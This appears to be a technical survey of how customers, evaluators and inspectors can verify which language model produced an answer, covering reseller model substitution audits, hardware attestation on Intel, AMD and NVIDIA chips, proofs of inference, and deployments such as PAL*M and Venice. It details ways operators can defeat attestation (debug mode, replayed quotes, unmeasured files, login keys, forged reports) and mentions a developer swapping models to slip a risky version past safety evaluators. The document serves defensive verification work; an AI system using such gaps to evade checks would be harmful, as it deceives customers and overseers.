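# Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs of inference as ways to verify which model acted

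## What it means to verify which model acted

A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Most users never have the weights. They send a request over the internet to a provider, which runs a model and returns the text under a model's name, but nothing in that exchange proves that the named model produced it.

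Two technologies can tie a text to the model that produced it. In hardware attestation, the chip running the model signs a statement about the software it has loaded. In a cryptographic proof of inference (inference means running a trained model), the provider computes a mathematical proof that one fixed set of weights produced the text. A verifier, which can be a person, program or institution, checks either kind of evidence.

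### Substitution and how often it happens

A provider can save computing time by answering requests with a smaller model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists what a provider can change without telling anyone. It can switch to a smaller or older model when traffic is heavy, or round the weights to fewer digits (quantization). It can skip some of the model's layers, cut off the beginning of a long conversation, shorten the model's hidden reasoning, or send back a stored answer to a similar question. Many customers buy through a router or reseller that passes requests on, and which could also change what they receive. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that swap models to save money, and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

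*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", services that resell access to commercial models without documenting where they get it, often to customers in countries the developers do not serve. Starting from the code published with papers at two conferences, the researchers traced 17 such services in 187 research papers. They then tested three popular services on eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, a total of 24 endpoints, and compared each endpoint with the developer's official service. To identify the model behind an endpoint, they used LLMmap, which sends chosen questions and matches the answers against a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one only loosely. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

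An unreliable tool could produce such figures even if no models had been swapped, so Zhang and colleagues also tested LLMmap on six endpoints they built themselves. Three were honest, serving the model they claimed to, and three substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm. Although the six endpoints covered only three kinds of swap and a match shows only which model is probably running, tool error is a poor explanation for eleven failures.

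It is less clear how far the result extends. BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), the company's own measurement over 14 days in April, found signs of substitution at 10 of 171 endpoints and persistent signs at 2 of 149. The samples differ because Zhang and colleagues picked services that conceal their sources and left out routers that disclose them, and neither study gives a rate for the whole market.

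Customers seldom notice when a provider substitutes another model, partly because the two models can perform about equally well on a customer's tasks. In the audit, one endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.93% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.61%, so a customer asking science questions would have had little chance of telling them apart. The scores differ clearly only on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B gets 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini gets 14.44%.

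In the other result, LLMmap matched all three resold Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints to the right model, one of them loosely. Yet accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, fell from 83.82% at the official service to about 37% at the resellers. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Altered settings or an added prompt might lower accuracy even with the right weights. A user who had checked only the model's identity would still have received bad medical answers.

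Statistical tests on the output can detect some model substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues, tried the available tests against providers trying to evade detection. Tests on text needed many queries and failed to detect subtle substitutions. Tests on log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each possible next word, failed because production servers do not reproduce those scores exactly from one run to the next. The paper calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends hardware protection.

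The complaint about cost has since weakened. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask an endpoint to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compare its pattern of choices with that of a trusted endpoint. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. The method detected full substitution at high rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. The other complaint stands. The test measures behaviour and does not examine the weights, a harmless change of settings can cause a false alarm, and a reseller that recognises the test questions can send only those to the real model.

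### The claim in full

A verifier therefore needs more than a correct name. Written out, the claim is that these weights, with this code and these settings, received this input and gave this output, and that the message now in hand carries that output. In symbols, let $W$ stand for the weights, $C$ for the code, $s$ for the settings (number format, hidden prompt, the rule for choosing each next word), $x$ for the input and $r$ for the random numbers drawn along the way. Then the claim is

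$$y = C(W, s, x, r) \quad\text{and}\quad m \text{ carries } y,$$

where $y$ is the output, $m$ is the message received, and $W$, $C$ and $s$ are the ones the provider advertised.

Someone can cheat by changing any of these variables. Quantization changes $W$, skipping layers changes $C$, and reducing the reasoning budget changes $s$. A router that rewrites the question changes $x$. A provider can steer $y$ by redrawing $r$ until it gets an answer it prefers, while leaving everything else as claimed. Anyone between the model and the reader can change $m$. Grace Kind similarly divides the problem into the integrity of the input, the parameters, the model and the output.

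Evidence can be genuine and still cover only some of these letters. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from protected hardware, describes an example from its own engineering. Suppose a customer orders a model whose weights fill 140 gigabytes. The server's chip signs a statement of the software it loaded at start-up, and the customer confirms that the signature is valid. But the server reads the weights from disk after start-up, so the signed statement would be identical if the disk held a model a tenth the size. The customer therefore has evidence about $C$ but none about $W$.

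To fix this, Tinfoil puts a short fingerprint of the weights into the start-up configuration, which the chip does record, and adds code that compares every block read from disk with that fingerprint and returns an error if they differ. The evidence then covers $W$, but it may still not cover $m$. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes gateways, such as a reseller's server, that sit between the user and the protected machine and handle whatever travels outside the encryption. If the answer travels outside it, the gateway can rewrite the answer without invalidating the chip's statement.

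### The cryptographic tools

The fingerprint in that example is a hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same string. For very large files, engineers build a hash tree, or Merkle tree. They cut the 140 gigabytes into about 35 million blocks of 4 kilobytes, hash each block, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until a single root hash is left. Changing any bit changes the root. Checking one block takes only the hashes on the path from that block to the root, about 25.

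A digital signature shows who vouches for a piece of data. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. The signature doesn't show whether the data is true. A provider could attach the words "produced by model X" to every answer and sign both, but as Song points out, such a receipt is only a statement by the party that might be cheating.

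The signature becomes more useful when the key belongs to someone else. In attestation, it belongs to the chip. The chip vendor, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, certifies that a public key belongs to a genuine chip, usually through a certificate chain. A root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for the next, down to the key in the chip. A verifier who already knows the vendor's root key can check every link.

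The chip signs a list of measurements, which are hashes of the software loaded into an enclave. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. The provider owns the server, but it cannot forge the chip's signature as long as the signing key stays inside the chip.

A commitment is a short published value that binds the provider to one exact set of weights without revealing them. For open weights, a plain root hash is enough. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models, uses one that anybody can recompute from the published files. A developer with secret weights can mix random data into the calculation so that outsiders cannot test guesses about the weights. FlashProve, the proof system that Anthropic announced in November 2026, uses this kind of commitment, called a hiding commitment. With closed weights,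 a commitment lets a customer establish that today's model is the same as yesterday's. To learn whether the model is good, or is the one advertised, the customer needs somebody who has examined the committed weights.

Once the model has answered, the provider computes a proof of inference, which is a file derived from the full record of the calculation. The verifier runs a small program that checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output, and accepts or rejects it. This check takes far less computation than running the model, and in Song's design an ordinary processor can do it.

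Soundness means that a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability. Song, whose design tolerates cheating below a published size, aims to keep the chance of missing anything larger under $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The main proof in *Sable* is not zero-knowledge, because it discloses some values from the calculation to the verifier. That matters little when the weights are public and the verifier wrote the prompt, but a company whose weights are its main asset would be unlikely to accept it.

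### Why the verifier cannot simply run the model again

Anyone with the weights, the code, the settings, the complete input and the random numbers could repeat the calculation and compare the results. Customers of a closed model lack most of these. The developer keeps the weights secret, for commercial and sometimes security reasons, and the input usually includes a hidden prompt and hidden reasoning. Song notes that this also rules out activation fingerprints, which are short records of the numbers inside the model as it runs, because a verifier needs the weights to check them. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that most customers do not receive the model's scores for each word either, which makes a quantized or retrained copy hard to spot.

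That leaves only the developer able to repeat the run, and the developer may be the one under suspicion. Open weights would let customers try it themselves, but those who rent a model probably lack the expensive hardware needed to run it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes re-running large models locally as infeasible for clients.

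### Four cases

How much evidence is enough depends on who is asking. Four cases cover most of the range.

(a) A customer buys answers from a model's developer or through a router. The most likely cheat is a middleman who substitutes a cheaper model and keeps the difference in price, though a developer short of computing capacity has a similar temptation. The customer can usually wait for the evidence, because someone who learns on Friday that a cheaper model wrote Monday's answers can ask for a refund and run the work again. Wrong medical answers are an exception, since they can do harm before the customer learns of the substitution. The loss on a single request is a fraction of a cent, but the total harm grows with the number of requests and depends on how the answers are used. Of the 187 papers that Zhang and colleagues traced, 116 had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals,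 and some may report findings about a model that never ran.

(b) A company's purchasing agent, itself an AI system, is closing a deal with a supplier's agent. It may share a confidential price limit because the supplier claims to run a model with a good record of keeping confidences. The supplier controls the server, so it could instead run a model trained to extract such limits. It could also run the named model faithfully and then send a different message, so the link between $y$ and $m$ matters as much as the weights. The purchasing agent needs the evidence within seconds, before it commits, and with no human to interpret it. A mistake could cost up to the full value of the deal, and proof that arrives later can't undo the disclosure of the price limit.

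(c) An outside evaluator who has tested a model for dangerous behaviour needs to know that the public is getting the same model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a meeting held in May by the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, treats this as a promising early use of verification, since an evaluation may no longer be valid once the developer modifies the model. The developer might swap models on purpose, to save money or to get a risky version past the test. It might also ship a routine update without telling anyone, or an insider could tamper with the weights. Evidence that arrives hours or days late does little harm, but it must keep coming for as long as the model is in service. It must also cover ordinary traffic, because a developer who can recognise the evaluator's requests can treat them differently. If a change goes undetected, regulators and users will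 rely on safety results for a different model from the one in use.

(d) An inspector checks whether a state or a company keeps to an agreed limit on what it runs in its own data centre. The inspected party owns the building and the machines and employs the staff. It can open a server in a laboratory and spend months extracting a key, and a state with its own chip industry may also control the signing keys. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary describes attestations produced inside the data centre of an adversary with a state's resources as unlikely to suffice on their own. The inspector can wait days or weeks for an answer, provided nobody can alter the records in the meantime. A false all-clear lets one party get ahead while the others hold back, and a false alarm could end the agreement.

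## How to check an attestation from an enclave

Providers of attested inference usually run the model in a confidential virtual machine, an enclave large enough to hold a complete operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both protect the CPU and its memory, but GPUs do nearly all of a language model's arithmetic. NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode to its GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) note in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. A verifier needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU, and the customer's software should check it before sending a prompt.

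### From start-up to a signed quote

The provider's hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a server, decides which disk image to load. A dishonest provider can load a doctored one, but it cannot hide the choice. Before the virtual machine runs its first instruction, Intel's TDX module hashes the initial contents into a register called MRTD. As start-up continues, hashes of later components, such as the core of the operating system and its settings, go into four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. Software cannot set these four to a value of its choice. It can only extend them:

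$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \parallel H(\text{component})),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\parallel$ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so a program that loads late cannot erase the trace of one that loaded early. On AMD machines the equivalents are a launch measurement and the registers of a virtual security chip, according to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation of a Canadian company that sells encrypted inference.

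A measurement covers only what the system's designers include in it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two gaps in Meta's system, which uses AMD enclaves and NVIDIA GPUs to run AI features, such as summaries, on private WhatsApp messages. The system read a configuration file after the chip had taken its measurements, so an insider at Meta could have added a line that loaded a malicious library without invalidating the attestation. The hypervisor also supplied unmeasured tables describing the machine's hardware, and it could have used them to add a fake device with access to the enclave's memory. Meta now restricts what the file may contain and checks the tables during start-up, so that tampering with them changes the measurement.

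The chip must then report the measurements in its registers to a remote verifier. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) describe this process on Intel hardware in their paper on *PAL\*M*, a system that attests properties of large models. Software in the enclave requests a report and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own data in the REPORTDATA field. The processor combines these bytes with the measurements and adds an authentication code that only that processor can compute. The report then passes through the untrusted hypervisor to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program in its own enclave. If the authentication code is correct, the quoting enclave signs the report to produce the quote. An AMD chip signs its report itself.

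A genuine TDX quote can still be worthless, because TDX has a debug mode in which the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's private memory. A machine in debug mode produces a quote with a valid signature, and the only sign of debug mode is one bit set to 1. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft by Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, describes a common format for verification results and gives that bit its own field.

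### The GPU's separate report

The CPU's quote does not show what kind of GPU is attached. The GPU has its own key, certificate and measurements. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the procedure. The verifier picks a random number, the driver passes it to the GPU, and the GPU returns a signed report. The verifier then checks the GPU's certificate and the report's signature, and compares the measurements of the driver and the GPU's built-in software with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. NVIDIA also runs an online service that makes this comparison and signs the result.

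Without a GPU report, the verifier knows what ran on the CPU but not where the model's arithmetic took place. An ordinary GPU would leave the weights and results open to the operator. A GPU report alone is even weaker evidence because it covers the driver and firmware but not the model. Intel's documentation says the GPU also depends on the CPU's enclave to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data flowing between them.

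The verifier also has to check that the two reports belong together, because a provider could otherwise combine a genuine quote from one server with a genuine GPU report from another. In PAL\*M, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys at start-up, and the evidence that the CPU signs includes the GPU's report. The format that Kostal and colleagues propose has a field for whether the parts are provably bound to each other. Its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown", and a cautious verifier treats "unknown" as "false".

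### The fresh random number

Anyone who has a copy of a quote can send it again, so the verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, and requires both the quote and the GPU report to contain it.

WhatsApp's system originally did not include a nonce from the client in its attestations. Trail of Bits explains that an attacker who broke into one enclave once and stole its connection keys could have kept the attestation and presented it indefinitely from a fake server anywhere. Every user who connected to that server would have sent messages to the attacker. Meta now puts a random value from each connection into the attestation report.

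Some systems handle freshness through a third party. For its TDX machines, Cohere has Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, send the nonce and check the evidence. The service then issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the customer's software checks. For AMD machines, the customer's software sends its own nonce and checks the CPU evidence directly. The token is simpler to check, but the customer has to rely on Intel's service as well as its chip, and on an expiry time instead of a response to the customer's own nonce. Intel offers customers proof that the service itself ran unmodified code in enclaves.

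### Certificates, reference values and firmware

The verifier now follows the certificates from the signing key up to the vendor's root key. On Intel machines it must also confirm that Intel's quoting enclave signed the quote. A widely used checking library left this out until early 2026, according to the *dstack Security Update* (2026) from Phala, a company that hosts enclaves using the open-source software dstack. Without this check, a verifier could have accepted quotes from an unauthorised signer. Phala rated the flaw critical, fixed it and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

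Vendors can revoke a certificate, for instance after a key leaks, so the verifier also asks the vendor for the certificate's current status. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a separate nonce for this request. Without one, an attacker could replay an old reply from before the revocation.

The verifier now has authentic measurements but still needs to match the hashes to known software. The provider can publish the expected values, which lets customers notice a change. It can also publish the source code with a build process that always gives the same result, so anyone can rebuild the software and compare hashes. Cohere publishes its reference values in signed releases and records the signatures in a public log, which makes it harder to show one customer a special version.

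Some systems skip this comparison. Andrew Miller's registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, tests providers' attestations every day. In its May 2026 snapshot, NEAR AI's gateway checked that the machines behind it were genuine TDX machines with current firmware, but it had no list of approved software, so any such machine would pass whatever software it ran. Customers could make this comparison themselves with client software that kept its own list.

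The last hardware check is whether the chip's firmware, its low-level software, is up to date. Vendors patch security holes in firmware, and an unpatched chip may leak the keys that everything else depends on. Intel publishes the data needed to grade a machine's patch level, along with advisories explaining any problem. Until February 2026, dstack's verifier displayed the grade but did not reject outdated machines. WhatsApp's client had a subtler flaw. It relied on the patch level that the firmware reported, so compromised old firmware could report a newer version. Meta now reads the level from a certificate signed by AMD.

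If all of these checks succeed, the vendor is honest, and nobody has physically attacked the chip, the verifier knows that a genuine, up-to-date machine is currently running known software. The verifier doesn't yet know which model that software has loaded.

### Tying the evidence to the weights

As the Tinfoil example showed, a launch attestation doesn't cover weights that load later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how it can also leave out whole programs. The company's attestation covers a whole server node, and customers' programs start on that node afterwards in containers (packages of software with everything they need to run). So two groups of containers on the same node have identical launch attestations even if they run different programs.

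The provider therefore has to add a fingerprint of the weights to the attestation. Tinfoil puts the fingerprint in the start-up configuration. PAL\*M hashes the weights when they enter the enclave's protected memory and places the hash in the signed report. In both designs the measured code does the hashing, so the hash is reliable only if that code is correct.

Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a badly specified hashing scheme can give two different models the same hash, even if the hash function is secure. If the code hashes the original file and then rounds the weights before running the model, the hash identifies the unrounded model, which never ran. Two models can also share a hash if the scheme leaves out the order or shape of the weight tables. A verifier should look for a hash that covers the final number format and the architecture.

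Some providers protect weights by encrypting them and releasing the key only to attested code. In Confidential AI's design, the model's owner ships an encrypted volume to the customer, and a key server, which also runs in an enclave, releases the key once the serving program passes attestation. This keeps the customer from copying the weights. It is weaker as evidence of which model answered, because a program that can decrypt the right weights might still load others. The verifier would have to read the measured code to rule that out.

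Even a reported model name can reveal a substitution if the client compares it with the name it requested. In Miller's registry, a client that did this with NEAR AI's evidence on 5 May 2026 found that its request for DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. A customer who had checked only that the enclave was genuine would have accepted the answer.

### Tying it to the connection and the answer

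A nonce proves that a quote is fresh, but not that it came from the machine answering the prompt. A dishonest provider could forward the customer's nonce to a genuine enclave running the right model, return the genuine quote, and answer the prompt from a cheaper machine. To prevent this, the enclave creates an encryption key pair at start-up, keeps the private key in protected memory, and puts the public key or its hash into REPORTDATA. The customer encrypts the prompt to that public key, so only the attested enclave can read it. Cohere's client won't connect unless the key matches REPORTDATA.

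The encrypted connection also protects the answer on its way back, which is enough for a customer who just wants to use the answer. But it can't prove to anyone else which model produced the answer, because both ends share the keys that protect the traffic, so the customer could fabricate a transcript. A researcher who wants to show readers which model produced a dataset needs a signature on each output, as does a buyer in a dispute with a supplier.

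An enclave can tie an answer to its attestation by signing a hash of the request and the answer with a key that the attestation covers. Phala's *Private Inference* offers a signed receipt for every response, which the customer can check against a fresh attestation. Phala's gateway signs the receipt, so the receipt proves which text the gateway returned. To check the model behind the gateway, the customer has to follow a reference in the receipt to the evidence about the next machine. Cohere attaches an attestation certificate to every response, which identifies the environment that served it. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* suggests keeping these certificates as records, but a certificate can settle a dispute over a response's wording only if it also covers the text.

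### PAL\*M, which puts everything in one quote

Chantasantitam and colleagues combine these bindings. A requester sends PAL\*M an operation, a challenge and the inputs. For a single answer, PAL\*M hashes the question $q$, the model $M$, its tokenizer $T$ (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads) and the response $a$. The signed evidence then covers

$$\text{Chal},\; h(q),\; h(M),\; h(T),\; h(a),\; \text{GPU report},$$

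together with the name of the operation and the measurement of the virtual machine. For a conversation it also covers a hash of everything said so far, so the provider cannot quietly drop the beginning. The verifier compares $h(M)$ with a reference value from a source it trusts. For an open model, it could compute that value from the published files.

One quote covers the weights $W$, the code $C$, the input $x$ and the output $y$. PAL\*M's list for an answer has no entry for the settings $s$, so the quote covers them only if the measured software fixes them. The random numbers $r$ are harder to check, because every redrawn answer comes with its own valid quote. Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend challenges that expire, and evidence for whole conversations instead of single answers. These measures limit the number of attempts, but a provider could still redraw answers before the challenge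 expires unless the software derives its random numbers from the challenge.

PAL\*M can also attest other operations, including fine-tuning and evaluation, which helps the outside evaluator in case (c). An attested evaluation covers the model, the test set and the score, and an attested answer to a member of the public covers the model that gave it. If the two model hashes match, the answer came from the model that the evaluator tested. Comparing the hashes doesn't require access to the weights.

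The prototype ran on an Intel server with one H100. With Llama-3.1-8B, a 15-gigabyte open model, a single attested answer took 43.3 seconds, compared with 14.5 seconds in the same enclave without PAL\*M. Hashing took about 27 seconds, and producing the CPU and GPU evidence took 0.75 seconds. A conversation of 50 prompts took 256 seconds with PAL\*M and 227 without it, because the model has to be hashed only once. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a formal model of a protocol, to confirm that the protocol met their security goals. In the formal model, they assumed the chips were trustworthy and left out physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing.

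### A real deployment: Venice

Venice sells access to many AI models through one interface and offers two modes that use enclaves. According to its documentation, prompts in one of them still reach the company's servers in readable form, and only the end-to-end encrypted mode hides them. In August 2026 Bednar, the developer of a client program for the encrypted mode, published an examination of that mode, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, which describes what the evidence covers. A summary that Bednar posted on the social network Nostr as Juraj (2026) gives a numbered list of the gaps.

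A prompt passes through a gateway that Phala operates, then a router, then a server with GPUs. The customer's software encrypts the prompt to a key in the gateway's TDX quote, and the gateway decrypts it. The customer checks only the gateway, whose measured code is supposed to require a quote from the next machine, check it, and tie the connection to the key in that quote. The gateway also signs a receipt containing a hash of the quote it received. Bednar downloaded that quote and found it valid against Intel's certificates, so the evidence was sound as far as the router.

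The evidence was valid, but the software it covered had problems. The gateway ran a development version of its operating system, with remote login enabled, and nobody had published that version for outsiders to rebuild. The gateway's start-up script could install a login key for the administrator account. The attestation did not reveal whether it had done so, because that information was encrypted. Anyone with such a key could read every prompt and alter the program while it ran.

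The gateway also compiled its own program at each start-up. A sound deployment uses a finished program whose exact hash appears in the measurement. Venice's measurement instead identified a version of the source code, and the build used a stored cache that nobody measured. A verifier could establish the source version but not which program the build produced, because a poisoned cache could change the program without changing the measurement.

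The links between machines were also weak. The gateway could refuse to forward a prompt when the next machine failed its check, but the operator had left that setting off on Venice's route. The gateway therefore forwarded the prompt even after a failed check, and the failure was recorded in the receipt. When Bednar's client asked for strict enforcement, Venice's interface rejected the request. The gateway also did not publish the nonce it had sent to the next machine, so a customer could not rule out that the quote was an old one.

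Nobody had measured the GPU server's software or the model weights. Bednar leaves the weights off the numbered list because the examination was about privacy, and a substituted model gives worse answers but does not leak the prompt. For a customer who wants to know which model answered, the unmeasured weights are the most serious gap, because someone who performed every check correctly would learn a good deal about the gateway but nothing about $W$.

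In May 2026, Miller's registry recorded the same kind of development image, with the same route for a login key, on all of Phala's own models at the reseller RedPill. According to the registry, switching to the production image, which has no remote login, would fix this without further changes. Measuring the serving software and the weights takes more work, but Tinfoil and PAL\*M show that it is feasible.

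### Models that need several GPUs

Large models often do not fit on one GPU, so the connections between GPUs also matter. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a server with eight NVIDIA Blackwell B300 GPUs. The GPUs exchange data through switches, and a control program called Fabric Manager divides the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different customers. Fabric Manager runs on the host, under the operator's control and outside every customer's enclave.

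The division worked in practice. Two customers with two GPUs each saw only their own chips, and data moved between a customer's GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second. The customer could check the CPU's quote, each GPU's report and whether the connections appeared healthy. But Yin and Wang, who both work at Phala, found no way to bind three things into the evidence: the Fabric Manager program, its configuration, and the switches' routing tables, which determine where data between GPUs can go. The customer has to trust the operator for all three.

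Because of this gap, a complete set of valid reports doesn't establish how the chips were connected. An operator still can't pass off an ordinary GPU as a confidential one, since each chip signs its own report. A model that fits on one GPU avoids the issue. GPT-OSS-120B, a mid-sized model, takes up 59 gigabytes, and a B300 has about 267 gigabytes of usable memory. On Hopper servers, operators avoid sharing the switches by giving all the connected GPUs to a single customer, which leaves capacity idle. The format that Kostal and colleagues propose doesn't help here, because they assume that GPUs share no confidential data over these connections. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into its own enclave and signing the routing tables.

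### Who offers attested inference

Gloria Z finds a common pattern in the systems that Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have in production. The user's software checks an attestation and then opens an encrypted channel to the enclave. The check is only meaningful if the company also lets outsiders audit the source code or follow its releases in a public log. Apple uses its own confidential hardware, while WhatsApp relies on AMD and NVIDIA. The companies built these systems mainly to keep prompts private, which requires proof of which code is running but not necessarily of which weights.

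WhatsApp's outside auditors had the deepest access of any described here. Trail of Bits reported 28 issues, eight of them serious. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 fully and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and published an explanation. Other researchers can check less because they still can't fully reproduce the images that run in the enclaves.

Cohere launched its encrypted service on 16 September 2026. Cohere says any change to the model changes the measurement, which would make the service one of the few commercial ones whose evidence covers the weights. Its documentation also describes the code as open source and reproducible. At the launch, though, Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company still planned to release the full serving software. A customer should check whether the source for the version in use is available, since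 without it a matching hash shows only that Cohere approved the software.

Smaller providers include NEAR AI, Phala and Confidential AI. Miller's registry gives the best view of how they perform in practice. Its May 2026 snapshot lists 22 endpoints from four providers, and only one passed all the automated checks required for its type. Eleven returned no evidence that the registry's program could read, sometimes because the model was no longer offered or the server did not respond, so the count reflects reliability as much as security. The other eleven returned evidence, nine of them in under six seconds, which is fast enough for the purchasing agent in case (b) if its software can handle the result.

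### Failures and how they show

Software can detect most failures from the evidence alone. Other failures don't change the evidence, so the verifier has to check the published configuration or treat the point as unproved.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Debug mode is on | The signature is valid, but the debug bit is 1 |
| Someone replays old evidence | The nonce is missing or differs from the one the verifier sent |
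| The wrong program signed the quote | The signer's identity is not that of Intel's quoting enclave |
| Firmware is out of date | The patch level in the vendor's certificate is below the required minimum |
| The vendor has revoked a key | The status reply is "revoked", or no fresh reply arrives |
| The GPU is ordinary or belongs to another machine | The GPU report is missing, or nothing binds it to the CPU's quote |
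| The software is unknown | The measurement matches no published release, or a rebuild gives another hash |
| The machine chooses or builds code after measurement | The quote looks normal; the start-up script contains build steps or reads unmeasured files |
| The operator can log in | The image is a development version, or the script accepts a login key; actual use may leave no trace |
| The provider swapped the model | The weight hash or model name is wrong; with neither in the evidence, nothing shows |
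| Another machine answers | The connection's key differs from the key in the quote |
| Someone altered the answer | Its hash differs from the signed one; without a signature on the output, a third party sees nothing |
| A later machine failed its check | The receipt records the failure, although the answer arrived normally |
| The switches between GPUs are misconfigured | Current evidence does not cover the routing tables, so nothing may show |

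## What accepting an attestation takes on trust

A customer who checks every signature, nonce and measurement still relies on assumptions that these checks can't test: the chip vendor has guarded its keys, the chip works as designed, the operator of any verification service between the chip and the customer reports honestly, and nobody has tampered with the machine. If one of these assumptions is false, the evidence usually looks the same.

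### The vendor's keys

Each chain of certificates ends at a root key that the vendor holds. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a key can produce valid attestations of any software without owning a chip. Someone with a certified key on a laptop could sign a statement that a genuine enclave had loaded the advertised weights, even though an ordinary server was running a different model. The customer's software would accept the statement because every certificate would be valid.

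The damage from a leaked key depends on which key it is. Someone with the key from a single chip can sign attestations as that machine until the vendor finds out and revokes the certificate. If the vendor's root key leaks, whoever has it can certify any number of machines that don't exist. The vendor would then have to replace the root, and customers would have to stop trusting everything certified under the old one.

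A government could also force a vendor to help. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone who works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves, argues that the United States could do this with a national security letter, which demands records and forbids the recipient to reveal the demand. The United States issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. According to the post, Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the secret keys of the chips they ship, so a letter could make them hand the keys over. Its author calls this speculative. A demand for records might reach a stored key, but making a vendor certify a new one would probably take a different kind of order.

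Neither possibility matters much to a customer who suspects a reseller of saving money. They matter more to the inspector in case (d), because the inspected state may have power over the vendor.

Keys can also leak without the vendor's help. Intel (2024) reported that in August 2024 a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies said he had extracted a root key of SGX, Intel's older enclave technology. In March 2026 he announced that he had extracted another from Gemini Lake, a line of low-cost consumer processors. Intel (2026) replied that the second claim affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, that the work relied on old flaws with existing fixes, and that TDX is not affected. The servers that run large models don't use these processors, but the claims still matter because a vendor can't replace keys built into silicon with an update.

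### The chip and its firmware

A design flaw affects every machine of the same type, and an operator may be able to exploit it without opening the case. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's server processors that could let a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack needs only software and succeeds every time. In September *Mior* (2026) described a second software-only attack on the same AMD technology, which exploits a related weakness and also produces forged reports that pass verification.

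Vendors can usually patch flaws of this kind, and a customer who checks the firmware version can then refuse unpatched machines. Gloria Z advises treating every older version as insecure as soon as a patch exists. But the version check doesn't help before a flaw is disclosed. Anyone who had found Fabricked a year earlier could have forged reports showing what was then the newest version number.

Other flaws leak information instead of allowing direct forgery. Some of these leaks violate a customer's privacy but hardly affect the question of which model answered, as when another user of the same server learns the customer's prompt. Leaks of signing keys are far worse. Gloria Z gives the example of PlunderVolt, an attack that misused Intel's controls for voltage and speed to cause errors that revealed keys.

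### The cloud's own verification service

On some clouds the customer never checks the chip's evidence directly. Microsoft's Azure runs a verification service that examines the evidence and gives the customer a signed result. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls this service a black box, because the customer relies on Microsoft's signature and can't repeat the check. The chip's launch measurement on Azure also covers a layer of Microsoft's software beneath the customer's operating system, and that layer then reports what the customer's system loaded. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but outsiders can't confirm that the running program was built from it.

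Google passes on Intel's evidence in its standard form, so customers can check it themselves. But Google does not publish the source code of the firmware that starts the virtual machine. According to the same post, Google's reference values also leave out the tables that describe the machine's hardware, the same gap that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system. Google could insert a back door through either the firmware or the tables. Amazon's Nitro system doesn't encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's chips do, and Amazon signs the attestation with its own root key. The customer has to trust the cloud company on all three.

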